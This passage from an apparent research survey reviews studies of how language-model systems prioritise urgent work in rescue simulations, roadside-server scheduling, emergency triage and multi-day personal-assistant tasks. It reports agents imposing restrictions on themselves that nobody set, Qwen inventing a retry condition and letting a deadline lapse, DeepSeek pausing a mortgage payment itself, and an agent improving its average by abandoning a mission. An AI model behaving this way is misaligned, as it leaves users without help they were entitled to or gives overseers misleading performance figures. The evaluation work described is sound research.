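Reaching urgent victims sooner also made no difference to the outcome, because victims didn't deteriorate and each rescue was worth the same at step 5 or step 50, whether or not the victim was urgent. So an agent loses nothing by ignoring the urgency labels, and following them may send it to someone it can't fully help. In the scenario with Alpha and Bravo, the label pointed Alpha to the wrong victim.

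Giving up may also improve an agent's average. If the average covers only the victims an agent helped, an agent that helps one urgent victim at step 4 and another at step 16 averages 10 steps, while an agent that helps the first and then calls off the mission averages 4.

In other rescue simulations, waiting does have consequences. In a 2024 example, simulated robots directed by a language-model system called LLaMAR kept searching for a person while a fire spread until they could no longer control it. A fire takes longer to put out the longer it burns, so searching first can be a mistake even though it sounds right. The classic scheduling rules assume that a task's duration doesn't depend on when it starts, so they don't cover this case either.

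Newer systems can do well in such conditions. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation*, Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues (2026) simulated a city where fire spreads from block to block. Robots must escort groups of moving people to safety before a deadline passes or the fire reaches them. The language model decides what needs doing and which jobs must come before others. Ordinary code then assigns the jobs to ground robots to minimise the total time, while drones chosen by the model patrol the city under a fixed procedure. The program calls the model again when a job fails, new people appear or all the robots have finished, so the model can change its priorities as the situation changes.

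This system rescued 98% of the civilians, compared with 89% for the strongest competing design, and used a sixth of the tokens. The competing design also relied on a language model, so the result supports this division of work but doesn't show how well a fixed rule would have done alone.

### Urgent and important tasks on roadside servers

Self-driving cars can send some of their computing to roadside servers. The car may be unsafe if a server detects an obstacle late, while a late map update is only a nuisance. Engineers call a system that handles both kinds of work "mixed-criticality". Criticality is a form of importance, so a map update may be due sooner than an obstacle check and still matter less.

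Zakerian (2026), in *When Do LLM Agents Help?*, simulated such servers with 200 tasks per run, 120 of them time-critical and 80 "best-effort". Finishing a time-critical task by its deadline scores 2 points, and finishing a best-effort task on time scores 1. The rule works like this:

1. Collect the tasks in batches of 40, in the order they arrive.
2. Put the time-critical tasks in each batch first, and sort by earliest deadline within each class.
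3. Give each task in turn to the server that can finish it soonest.
4. If no server can finish it by its deadline, drop it.

The last step keeps the servers from working on tasks that are already lost. Zakerian compared the rule with 15 established methods over 60 runs.

| Method | Time-critical tasks on time | Best-effort tasks on time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 90.2% | 73.1% | 274.9 |
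| The rule, with settings adjusted by trial and error | 90.1% | 73.2% | 274.9 |
| Genetic algorithm, the best established method | 83.8% | 81.8% | 266.5 |
| Earliest deadline first | 79.9% | 81.2% | 256.6 |

Putting time-critical tasks first mostly shifts missed deadlines from time-critical tasks to best-effort ones. In a version of the rule that Zakerian used to test each part separately, this ordering saved about five more time-critical tasks per run than sorting by deadline alone, but lost about nine more best-effort tasks. Time-critical tasks score 2 points and best-effort tasks score 1, so the net gain is less than 2 points on a score of about 270. The ordering breaks even when a time-critical task is worth roughly 1.7 times a best-effort one. The true ratio is presumably much higher for a car that might hit something, so the ordering would matter a good deal there.

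Batch size made a larger difference. The test version finished 79.5% of the time-critical tasks on time with batches of one task, 89.6% with batches of 40, and 94.2% with batches of 200. The last figure is suspicious, because 200 tasks are the entire run. A real scheduler that waited for every task to arrive before ordering any would miss many of the early deadlines. Zakerian says that larger batches delay decisions, but the formula for finishing times does not include this delay, so a task can start as soon as it reaches a free server. The rule's lead over the established methods, which had to decide as tasks arrived, therefore seems to come partly from knowing what would arrive next.

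This flaw matters less for the comparison with the language model, which worked on top of the same rule and had the same advantage.

### What the model added

The model, a version of Claude Haiku, set the rule's parameters for each batch but never chose individual tasks. It based these settings on a summary of each server's load and of recent missed deadlines. For example, it could change how the rule broke ties, or drop best-effort tasks early if they had no chance of finishing on time. In the full version, the model also reviewed the results after every second batch and could then set how far to push back best-effort work and whether to follow the deadlines strictly.

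For comparison, Zakerian used a bandit, a simple learning method that takes its name from slot machines. It tries different settings, records the results and favours those that have worked best. The version in this study, UCB1, picks the setting with the highest value of

average result so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of choices made so far and n is how often the bandit has tried that setting. The second term is large for settings it has rarely tried, so it keeps exploring. The bandit doesn't know what any setting means, which makes it a useful check on whether a model's reasoning achieves more than trial and error.

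Under steady load, neither the bandit nor the model improved on the rule. The rule already scored 87% of an upper limit calculated with full knowledge of the future, and much of the remaining gap came from lacking that knowledge.

Zakerian then introduced two disruptions. One was a surge of 40 safety-critical tasks with tight deadlines, as might happen when many cars reach a busy junction at once. The other was a server failure.

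| Time-critical tasks on time | Surge | Server failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 75.73% | 88.10% |
| Rule with bandit | 75.69% | 87.96% |
| Rule with model, deciding before each batch | 76.26% | 88.24% |
| The same, with the model's reviews | 76.33% | 88.05% |

The model's gains in the surge are statistically significant (p = 0.004 and 0.005) but small. Assuming the surge brings the number of time-critical tasks to 160, the model finished about one more on time per run. The best possible schedule would have finished about 83% on time, or roughly twelve more tasks than the rule alone. After the server failure, the rule was already sending work to the remaining servers, and the model made no significant difference.

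Zakerian credits the gain in the surge to the model's grasp of the situation, since the bandit adjusted the same parameters without success. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the bandit replaced only the model's reviews, which happen at most twice in a 200-task run, so it had little chance to learn by trial and error. The reviews hardly helped the model either, raising its result from 76.26% to 76.33%. Almost all the gain came from the decisions before each batch, and Zakerian didn't test a bandit in that role. A second fixed rule, such as pushing best-effort work further back whenever time-critical tasks start to miss their deadlines, might have produced the same gain. The results for the surge also cover only time-critical tasks, so it isn't clear how completing the extra task affected other work.

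The gain might disappear on a real road. In a test with live calls, the model answered 27 times per run and took an average of 3 seconds each time. Zakerian acknowledges that at realistic traffic levels the answer would arrive too late for its batch, so the servers would have to keep using the previous settings. At the start of a surge, those settings would be the ones chosen for the quieter period before it.

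The study has other limits. Its simulator uses fixed communication delays and only one kind of surge, and Claude Haiku is a lightweight model. A stronger model might recover more of the twelve tasks, but it would probably take longer to answer.

### When a model earns its cost

A fixed rule is hard to beat when everything that matters is already a number, such as a deadline, a distance or a stock of medicine. A program following one responds almost immediately, keeps track of what it has done and doesn't stop halfway. Choosing a good rule is the hard part, and a poor one can do great damage.

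*DynaSchedBench* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) tested ten mostly small models and 24 fixed rules on simulated factories where new jobs arrive and machines break down. It measured how much longer each method's schedule took to finish all the work than the best known schedule. The best rule took 1.11% longer, the median rule 1.94% and the worst 51.52%. The models took between 1.01% and 1.93% longer, so a model was about as good as a good rule and far safer than a rule chosen without testing. But a factory that can simulate its own work could test all 24 rules and keep the best one. The study also provides little evidence about urgency, because it measured total finishing time and not missed deadlines.

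A model can also write the rule in advance. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a description of a problem type and had it return a program that would solve any instance. In one group of problems, servers have to choose which queue to work on next. The model's programs matched the best possible result on seven small networks of queues. On six larger networks, they achieved costs 5% lower on average than the best method in an earlier study, although they did worse on one of the six.

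This removes the latency problem, but it depends on a precise description of the task. When Baek asked for a single program to handle every type of queueing network, it performed much worse than separate programs for each type. Baek also gave the model the exact value of every parameter. In the cases he examined closely, the model had adapted known methods, so it might do less well on a problem that nobody has studied.

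Consulting a language model during the work is most justified when the information that decides priority comes in words. *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a search for five missing hikers with ten drones. A written report includes details such as that one hiker is a seven-year-old who can't walk far, and that a passer-by saw the group at a fork in the trail at 10 o'clock. The model uses these clues, the map and the results so far to rank the areas to search, and an optimiser decides which drone goes where.

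This combination found all five hikers in each of five runs. Three search methods that ignored the clues found nobody. Three others used the clues to make a probability map at the start and found 2.6 to 3 hikers on average. When the model assigned the drones itself, it completed the search in only two of the five runs, so it apparently did better when it only had to judge where people were likely to be. The optimiser's exact assignments made little difference, since randomly assigning the same drones to the same areas also found everyone, on average 42 seconds later.

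The results also depended on the model. Qwen Flash, a weaker model, found 1.6 hikers on average and never completed the search. Qwen3 Max found everyone and needed slightly fewer rounds than the default model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it spent 142 seconds reasoning per round, compared with DeepSeek's 22, and finished about four minutes later. All the runs used the same map and clues, so they don't show how often a model would misread a different report. A convincing but wrong reading could send all ten drones to the wrong part of the map.

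## Judging which emergency patient is more urgent

A triage nurse in an emergency department has to work out how urgent each case is from what patients report and from measurements such as their heart rate. No countdown shows how long a patient can safely wait, and patients don't arrive labelled "urgent" or "not urgent" as the victims in the rescue simulation did. Several research groups have tested whether language models can judge urgency from the same kind of information. The models only had to give a judgement, so neither latency nor a surrounding program can explain their mistakes.

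### Five levels of urgency

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care. Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 180,057 patients at a Boston hospital to test language models. The last column below shows how nurses at the hospital rated these patients.

| Level | Condition | Example | Share of patients |
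|---|---|---|---|
| 1, immediate | Needs life-saving treatment at once | Cardiac arrest | 3.1% |
| 2, emergent | At high risk, confused or in severe pain | Signs of a stroke | 33.5% |
| 3, urgent | Stable, will probably need several kinds of test or treatment | Needs blood tests and a scan | 54.9% |
| 4, less urgent | Stable, will probably need one | Needs an X-ray | 8.2% |
| 5, non-urgent | Stable, will probably need none | Needs a new prescription | 0.3% |

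The nurse starts at the top and stops at the first description that fits. Dangerous vital signs, such as an adult heart rate above 100, can still move a patient from level 3 to level 2.

The Emergency Severity Index assigns levels 1 and 2 by how much danger the patient is in, and levels 3 to 5 by how much the staff will have to do. Levels 3 to 5 therefore describe the amount of work more than how soon it must start. The index also doesn't rank patients within a level, so doctors have to choose among them, partly by habit.

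Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are. It can delay treatment for a heart attack or a serious infection, and the patient may die. Over-triage is the opposite mistake, which ties up staff and beds and makes other patients wait longer. Some over-triage is sensible, because missing a critically ill patient is usually much worse. Suppose it does ten times as much harm as giving priority to someone who could have waited. If p is the probability that a patient is critically ill, the nurse should give them priority whenever 10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11 (about 9%). Most patients just above that threshold will turn out not to have needed priority. But if a nurse puts too many people on level 2, staff can no longer tell from the level which patients are in danger.

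Most tests of language models treat the urgency level a nurse or doctor recorded as the right answer, but that level is often wrong. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton et al., 2023) compared the levels recorded for 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments with the care patients went on to receive. It estimated that staff under-triaged 3.3% of patients and over-triaged 28.9%, and that the recorded levels identified only 66% of the critically ill. These figures partly reflect hindsight, because a nurse who assigns level 3 expecting two kinds of test is counted as over-triaging if the doctor orders only one.

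A model that disagrees with the record has departed from the order the staff expected, but it may still be right. Calling the disagreement an ordering error requires evidence that the model's order would have led to a worse outcome for this patient or someone else in the queue.

### Comparing patients two at a time

Researchers can show a model two patients and ask which one to see first, instead of asking it to assign each patient an urgency level. In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) prefer this method for sorting patients' messages to their doctors. They argue that clinicians disagree about what counts as "urgent" and that labels leave many messages tied. The difficulty with the pairwise method is combining the model's answers into a queue.

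Suppose Anna has chest pain, Ben is struggling to breathe, and Carla has a high fever and is confused. Comparing them two at a time, a model puts Anna before Ben because she may be having a heart attack, Ben before Carla because his breathing could fail within minutes, and Carla before Anna because the infection may have reached her brain. Each choice sounds reasonable, but no queue agrees with all three, because whichever patient goes first, the model has put another patient ahead of them.

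A sorting program might not detect that the model's judgements form a cycle, with Anna more urgent than Ben, Ben more urgent than Carla, and Carla more urgent than Anna. If the program requests only the first two comparisons, it puts Anna first and Carla last. If it requests only the last two, it puts Ben first and Anna last. Anna's place in the queue therefore depends on which comparisons the program requests, even though the model's judgements stay the same.

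Gatto and colleagues avoid this by comparing every pair and ranking patients by the share of comparisons they win. Anna, Ben and Carla would still tie, with one win each, but in a longer queue the comparisons with other patients usually break such ties. Ranking 30 patients takes 435 comparisons. Gatto and colleagues point out that a program can sort a doctor's inbox while the doctor is away and reuse old comparisons when a new message arrives. An emergency department has less time, although adding a patient to a queue of 30 takes only 30 new comparisons.

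Pokharel and colleagues measured how often such contradictions occur. They drew 500 patients from the Boston records, keeping the proportions of the five levels. Because the records are sensitive, they ran three small models on their own computer. Each model compared a random 40% of the possible pairs, or about 50,000, and they repeated this with a new random selection of pairs. For each patient, the model saw details such as age, sex, vital signs, pain score, main complaint and medication.

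A group of three patients like Anna, Ben and Carla is called a circular triad. The coefficient of consistency, ζ, compares the number of circular triads with the largest number possible:

ζ = 1 − circular triads / largest possible number of circular triads

A model scores 1 if it never contradicts itself and about 0 if it chooses at random. The random score is near 0 because chance makes about a quarter of all groups of three patients circular, which is close to the maximum possible in a long queue.

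| Model | ζ | Groups of three that are circular | Agreement between its two rankings (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.900 | 2.5% | 0.895 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.839 | 4.0% | 0.896 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.819 | 4.5% | 0.897 |

At these rates, a waiting room of 30 people would contain about 100 circular triads for Llama and 180 for Qwen. Some of these triads may come from the way the researchers read the answers. The models occasionally named one patient and then argued for the other, so a second model had to extract the final decision.

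The last column gives Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.9 means the rankings disagree on 5% of pairs. Pokharel and colleagues stress that no model was best on both measures, so people choosing a model should check both. For emergency patients, however, the three values of τ are nearly equal and Llama is the most consistent. The trade-off is clearer in their other data, on housing for homeless families, where Qwen's τ was 0.930 and Llama's was 0.880.

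A contradiction among three patients with similar needs does little harm, but one that involves a cardiac arrest could be fatal. In this pool, about 42% of random pairs share a recorded level, so many of the contradictions could be harmless. Pokharel and colleagues suggest otherwise, because the share of circular triads stayed the same as they added patients, whereas it would fall in a standard statistical model in which mistakes happen mostly between close neighbours. But the constant share does not show where the mistakes lie. They drew the smaller groups at random from the full set, and a random subset has, on average, the same share of circular triads as the full set wherever the mistakes are.

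Consistency also doesn't guarantee good judgement, since a program that always put the older patient first would score close to 1. Pokharel and colleagues call the nurses' levels the ground truth but don't report how often the models' choices matched them.

Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024) did measure this, with a different model and hospital, in *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults*. They gave GPT-4 the medical histories from the first doctor's notes for 10,000 pairs of patients with different recorded urgency levels. GPT-4 picked the patient with the more urgent level 89% of the time. On 500 of the pairs, it scored 88% and a junior doctor who read the same notes scored 86%.

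GPT-4's accuracy varied widely with the levels being compared. It was almost always right about level 1 against level 5, but only 75% right about level 2 against level 3 and 68% right about level 4 against level 5. Williams and colleagues consider the 68% the only significant weakness and think it is unlikely to matter clinically. The 75% seems more worrying, because level 2 patients shouldn't wait and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Level 2 against level 3 is also the most common decision, making up nearly two thirds of all pairs with different levels in the Boston pool. When Williams and colleagues weighted the results by how often each kind of pair occurs at their own hospital, GPT-4's overall accuracy fell to 83%. The test did not include pairs on the same level, where a doctor might find the choice hardest.

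### Triage during a conversation

In triage, the patient names a main complaint, and the nurse asks questions and takes measurements before settling on an Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six models on 425 conversations that language models generated from real patient records, and on 50 written by emergency clinicians. They asked each model for an ESI level at five checkpoints: after the first four turns, which contain the main complaint, and after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining turns.

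They scored the answers with quadratic weighted kappa, a common measure of agreement between two sets of ratings:

κ = 1 − total penalty / total penalty expected by chance

The penalty for each patient is the squared difference between the model's level and the recorded one. For a patient recorded as level 1, the penalty is 1 if the model answers level 2 and 16 if it answers level 5. The chance figure is the average total penalty after shuffling the model's ratings among the patients.

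Suppose five patients have correct levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model rates them 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3. The penalties are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 4, for a total of 6. Shuffling the ratings among the patients gives an average total of 12, so κ = 1 − 6/12 = 0.5. A perfect model scores 1, while a model that puts everyone on level 3 scores 0, even though its ratings are never off by more than two levels.

| Model | Complete record | First four turns | Whole conversation | Model chooses when to answer |
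|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.280 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.295 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.009 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.195 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.016 |

The first three columns of scores cover all 425 generated cases. For the last column, Srirag and colleagues used 50 of these cases, and at each checkpoint the model could answer or wait for more of the conversation. The best model scored 0.295. Three clinicians took the same test and scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943, although the paper's abstract gives their range as 0.887 to 0.929.

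The clinicians usually waited longer before answering. But answering too early can't be the models' main problem, because on the full set their answers were mostly worse after the whole conversation than after four turns. It isn't clear why the scores in the last column are so low. The option to wait may have confused the models, or these 50 cases may have been unusually hard for them. Even on the full set, though, no model scored above 0.497 at any checkpoint, which is also far below the clinicians' scores.

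The clinicians' scores look too high to be typical. The three clinicians had between three months and two years of experience in emergency departments, and *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez et al., 2025) cites agreement of 0.61 to 0.81 between human experts. The conversations were generated from cases with a known urgency level, so they may contain clearer clues than real patients give. If so, the models' failure to use those clues is more striking.

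All six models mostly used levels 2 and 3, even though the generated cases were spread almost evenly over the five levels. They under-triaged level 1 patients at every checkpoint. In a queue, someone in cardiac arrest could therefore end up tied with someone in severe pain. Combining the models by vote would mostly repeat their shared mistakes, because they agreed with one another (κ of about 0.7 on average) more than with the records.

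### The first complaint

Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the main complaint, meaning they settle on an urgency level early and don't revise it properly. To test this, they deleted parts of the conversations. Deleting turns from the first half after the complaint made almost no difference. Deleting the first four turns lowered the scores at the first checkpoint by 0.03 to 0.21.

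The effect had largely faded by the end of the conversation, though. Without the complaint, the final scores were at most 0.09 lower, and Gemma 4 31B's fell by only 0.01. If the complaint alone determined the level, deleting it should have lowered the scores much more. Evidently the models can reach about the same mediocre score from either the complaint or the rest of the conversation. One reason may be that they could guess the complaint fairly well from the later turns.

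There is better evidence that the models don't combine what they read. They could pick out warning signs in the later turns, and found more of them in the most urgent cases. But as the conversation went on, the four open models lowered the probability they gave the recorded level, typically to between a sixth and a half of its value after four turns. Three of the four did the same on the clinician-written conversations. Final scores there were higher, between 0.48 and 0.63, but the later turns again brought no clear improvement.

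Turning on extended reasoning, which Srirag and colleagues had switched off for the main test, didn't help either. Claude's score for the whole conversation fell from 0.346 to 0.289, and Gemma 4 31B's fell from 0.457 to 0.393.

### Why completed records give better results

Models often come close to human performance when they work from completed records. GPT-4, for example, scored 88% against the junior doctor's 86%. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) reports expert-level agreement for a system that looks up relevant material before it answers. Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained a model on records from a Bordeaux hospital and reached a κ of 0.718, within the range they cite for human experts.

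A large study from Thessaloniki is less encouraging. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the records of 39,375 patients from a hospital in the city and compared their answers with the urgency levels doctors had assigned on arrival. DeepSeek v3.1 agreed most closely with the doctors, with a κ of 0.467, followed by Gemini 2.5 at 0.465. GPT-5 scored 0.258 in its thinking mode and 0.176 in its instant mode. The abstract also gives Claude Sonnet 4 a score of about 0.467, but the detailed results give 0.402. On average, each of the seven models rated patients as more urgent than the doctors had.

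Much of the difference between these results comes from what information the texts contained. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.701 on Srirag and colleagues' complete records and 0.346 on conversations about the same patients. Whoever writes a record has already picked out the facts that matter, which is part of the skill of triage. In Williams and colleagues' study, a doctor had written the notes after triage, so they may contain facts that the nurse didn't have. In Thessaloniki, some records lacked vital signs, mainly for patients who clearly weren't very ill, which the doctors could see but the models couldn't.

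Patients' own messages are harder still to triage. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, asked six models to sort 300 online messages into self-care, a routine visit, urgent review and emergency care. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5 with twelve examples in its instructions, reached a macro-F1 score of 0.475 out of a maximum of 1. This score weights the four categories equally and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Such messages often leave out how long a symptom has lasted or how bad it is, so even a good judge may have to guess. Zhou and Li also counted under-triage, where a message is rated less urgent than it is, separately because it is usually more dangerous than over-triage. Quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, penalises both mistakes equally.

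The questions differed too. Williams and colleagues asked which of two patients was more urgent and left out ties, so a random guess had a 50% chance of being right. Choosing one of five urgency levels is harder. However, a model that rated every patient one level too urgent would score lower on agreement even though it put most of the queue in the right order.

κ also depends on the mix of patients. Srirag and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers from each level, while most patients in an ordinary department are on the middle levels. Random ratings are less wrong when few patients are on levels 1 and 5, so the same mistakes produce a lower κ. This may explain part of the gap between 0.701 in one study and 0.467 in the other. It can't explain the fall in κ from records to conversations, because the patients were the same.

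### Testing for sex and gender disparities

A model could always put men ahead of equally ill women and still give perfectly consistent answers. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect this. Guerra-Adames and colleagues looked for it by comparing each patient with an altered copy of the same patient:

1. They trained a model on hospital records to predict the level that staff had recorded.
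2. A second model rewrote each record, changing the patient's sex and leaving the medical details alone. Two reviewers checked 750 of these copies and found a few incomplete changes but no invented medical facts.
3. The trained model rated both versions.

In Bordeaux, the female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male one to receive a less urgent level. The same procedure gave a difference of 2.2 points with records from the Boston hospital. The difference disappeared in a model trained on records that didn't reveal the patient's sex.

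These net differences are small and don't prove that nurses under-triage women. The model learned from what staff wrote down, and nobody re-examined the patients. Guerra-Adames and colleagues present the result as a reason to investigate further.

The number of changes in either direction is more troubling for anyone who wants to use such a model. Swapping the patient's sex changed the predicted level in 8.4% of the Bordeaux pairs and 28% of the Boston pairs. Most of these changes cancelled out in the average, but a patient whose level changes still has a longer or shorter wait. The difference between the sexes was largest at level 3, which included more than half of all patients in Boston.

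## A personal assistant with deadlines over several days

A triage model's work ends once it has judged who is more urgent. A personal assistant that spots an urgent problem still has to act on it, often over several days and with other matters waiting. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OptionWorld*, put language-model agents in charge of simulated people's affairs for 60 days at a time. (They are not the group behind the burger game.)

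### How the simulation works

The eight simulated people include a retired tenant, a laid-off worker and the owner of a food business. Each has 24 problems for the agent to deal with, which Zhang and colleagues call targets. The agent is told to look after the person's affairs but isn't given a list of targets, so it must spot them in a stream of messages and records. In one case, an insurer reports an unpaid premium although an earlier bank receipt shows the payment, and the agent has until Day 37 to take a protective step.

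A day goes like this:

1. The agent receives the day's events, a list of available records, replies to its earlier requests and the notes it has saved.
2. It reads and compares records, looks up procedures, contacts people, asks the user for approval and carries out actions.
3. It saves notes for later and ends the day. For five of the six systems tested, the next day starts a new conversation, so what the agent concluded earlier is lost unless it wrote it down.

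The day doesn't end while the agent is thinking, so a slow answer isn't penalised here, unlike on Gaia2's simulated phone. The agent has to choose between tasks because quotas limit its actions. Each day it can inspect two new records, compare one pair, contact one person, ask for one approval and make one commitment. About 70 records appear over the 60 days, and the agent can inspect 46 of them.

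Each target also has a limited period in which the agent can still help. For one freelancer, a record inspected on Day 7 showed payment for a commercial software plan, but another inspected on Day 8 showed only a personal plan on the account. The agent could act from Day 8 to Day 16. DeepSeek wrote to the licensing desk on Day 8, and the desk returned the request on Day 9 because it lacked a case reference. DeepSeek sent a corrected version on Day 10, and the matter was resolved on Day 11. With the same delays, an agent that first wrote on Day 15 would have sent its correction on Day 17, a day too late.

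Zhang and colleagues score each target in six steps: whether the agent opened a relevant record, identified the problem, had the evidence to support its judgement, reached that judgement in time, took an acceptable action, and achieved the result. Only the last step counts as success, and it requires later feedback showing that the problem is solved or that the user still has an option they would otherwise have lost.

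### A rent review that missed its deadline

One of Qwen's failures began on Day 19, in the retired tenant's affairs. Qwen looked up the procedure for a rent review and found a reversible step with a deadline of Day 26. It tried the step, and the simulator rejected it with a message that the procedure and the evidence didn't match.

Qwen guessed that another record was missing. It saved a note to "retry after a companion entry" and set itself a reminder to look for that entry and try again by Day 24. On Day 24 the entry had still not arrived, so Qwen recorded that it had not retried, and the deadline passed two days later.

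The rejection had never required another record. Qwen invented that condition and then kept it in its notes. The same step might not have worked on a second attempt, but Qwen had a week to look for another way. Its Day 24 report mentions Day 26, so it hadn't forgotten the deadline either.

### Six systems and their results

Each system went through all eight simulations three times, which gave it 576 chances to resolve a target.

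| System | Opened a relevant record | Supported judgement in time | Acceptable action | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 85.1% | 77.8% | 68.6% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.5% | 78.1% | 57.1% | 48.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.9% | 54.9% | 40.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 81.4% | 54.3% | 40.8% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 30.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.8% | 50.2% | 28.0% | 23.6% |

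Astra and DeepSeek recognised about the same share of problems in time, but Astra acted on more of them. Astra also ran on different agent software from the other five models, so the model alone may not explain its lead. Results varied a good deal between runs; DeepSeek, for example, succeeded on 33% of the targets in one run and 57% in another.

The systems failed 2,096 times. Zhang and colleagues set aside 160 failures that came only from normal limits, such as quotas, and assigned one main cause to each of the other 1,936. Language models generated the initial labels, and people checked every one against the log.

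| Main problem | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information not gathered, combined or remembered | 584 | 30.2% |
| Available action not taken or adjusted | 412 | 21.3% |
| Restriction the agent imposed on itself | 366 | 18.9% |
| Wrong or outdated view of the situation | 123 | 6.4% |
| Mistake in carrying out an action | 39 | 2.0% |
| Too little evidence to tell | 412 | 21.3% |

The systems failed in different ways. Unused or badly chosen actions account for 48% of Grok's classified failures. Qwen limited its own actions in 30% of its failures, while Astra did so in only 2%.

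Zhang and colleagues found 122 cases in which an agent completed every required step by the deadline: it had the facts, reached a sound judgement, consulted both people involved, got the user's approval and carried out an action that the simulator accepted. The target still failed in 28 of these cases.

One of these concerned a mortgage instalment that a hardship letter had paused but the bank still planned to collect in full. In one run, DeepSeek asked the responsible office to apply the pause, which worked. In another, it treated the letter as settling the matter and itself paused the payment. The simulator accepted this, but nobody had resolved the conflict between the letter and the bank's instructions. Reordering the steps would not have helped, although starting earlier might have left time to correct the mistake.

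### How much of this is misordering?

An agent may miss a deadline because it worked on the wrong task first, because it didn't notice that a task had become urgent, or because it waited for permission it didn't need. Unnecessary waiting is fairly easy to identify in Zhang and colleagues' data, since agents often write down why they are waiting. The data contain partial evidence of whether an agent noticed that a task had become urgent, and almost none of whether it worked on the wrong task first.

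No label covers that last mistake. The definition of execution errors mentions ordering, but only for the steps of a single operation, so the 2.0% in the table does not estimate how often agents chose the wrong task. Suppose an agent uses its one contact of the day on a bill due in three weeks, and a clinic appointment expires that evening. Its failure to call the clinic could count as an unused action, or as a normal quota limit, which would exclude it from the analysis.

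To calculate the regret of such a choice, we would need to know how many targets an agent can resolve within the quotas. Zhang and colleagues checked that the hardest targets were solvable one at a time, but not that all 24 were solvable together. The best run in each simulation resolved between 17 and 20 targets, for a total of 151 out of 192, so at least 79% of the targets were achievable within the quotas. Astra averaged 62%, so overload can't explain all of the failures.

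The best evidence of poor priorities is how the agents used their inspections. In every run, the five systems other than Astra had used all 46 by Day 39 at the latest. For targets that appeared after Day 40, DeepSeek still obtained the key facts in time in 108 of 138 cases, while the other four did so in between 3 and 19. An agent can't know on Day 10 what will arrive on Day 45, so an early inspection that turns out to be wasteful is not necessarily a bad choice. Agents could also learn new facts by comparing two records, which had a separate quota. In 15 failures that Zhang and colleagues replayed, the agent still had between 9 and 22 comparisons left but overlooked one that would have supplied the missing facts.

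### Noticing that a task has become urgent

Agents rarely failed because they recognised a problem too late. Of the 2,096 failures, only 33 involved a supported judgement reached outside the allowed period. In 1,330 the agent never reached a supported judgement, in 523 it recognised the problem in time but took no acceptable action, and in the remaining 210 it acted without achieving the result.

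However, an agent can notice a problem and still miss its deadline. On Day 10, Gemini noticed that an inspection at the food business overlapped with a pickup. It tried to raise this with its contact, who was unavailable. By Day 15 the contact was available again and Gemini still had access to both times, but it didn't return to the question before the deadline on Day 22. It may have lost track of the date or given other matters priority.

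Zhang and colleagues restarted this case from Day 15 with one of two reminders. A general instruction to review unfinished matters led to no acceptable action in three attempts. An instruction that mentioned following up and retrying led to one acceptable action, on Day 22, but the agent didn't finish until Day 27. Neither reminder mentioned the deadline, so the experiment can't show whether the agent failed because it lost track of the deadline.

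*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests noticing more directly, through prospective memory, which means remembering to do something at the right later moment. An agent goes through a simulated week in 80 steps. It sees the clock, email and nine other sources of information only if it asks for them. At each step it continues an everyday activity and may also carry out one or more tasks that are due. Doing one task never forces it to miss another, so a missed task is not the result of a bad trade-off between tasks.

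Across eight models without special support, agents carried out 46% of the tasks for which they had to check the clock. With automatic prompts every 30 minutes to check for changes, they carried out 60% of these tasks, but only 16% of those that depended on another hidden source. The prompts also raised wrong actions from 199 to 489. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a library pickup because it never checked whether the book had arrived. In another, Qwen3-32B had a rescheduled task and a routine dose of medicine both due at 11:00. It checked the clock but did only the routine task.

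Newer models have similar trouble over longer periods. *VibeLifeBench* (2026) tested seven models on 200 everyday projects, such as a family trip or a renovation, most of which last several weeks. About a fifth of the events, such as a flight delay, happen without any notice to the agent. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 32.5 out of 100, and no model passed more than about a third of the checks on acting unprompted.

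### Waiting for permission that nobody required

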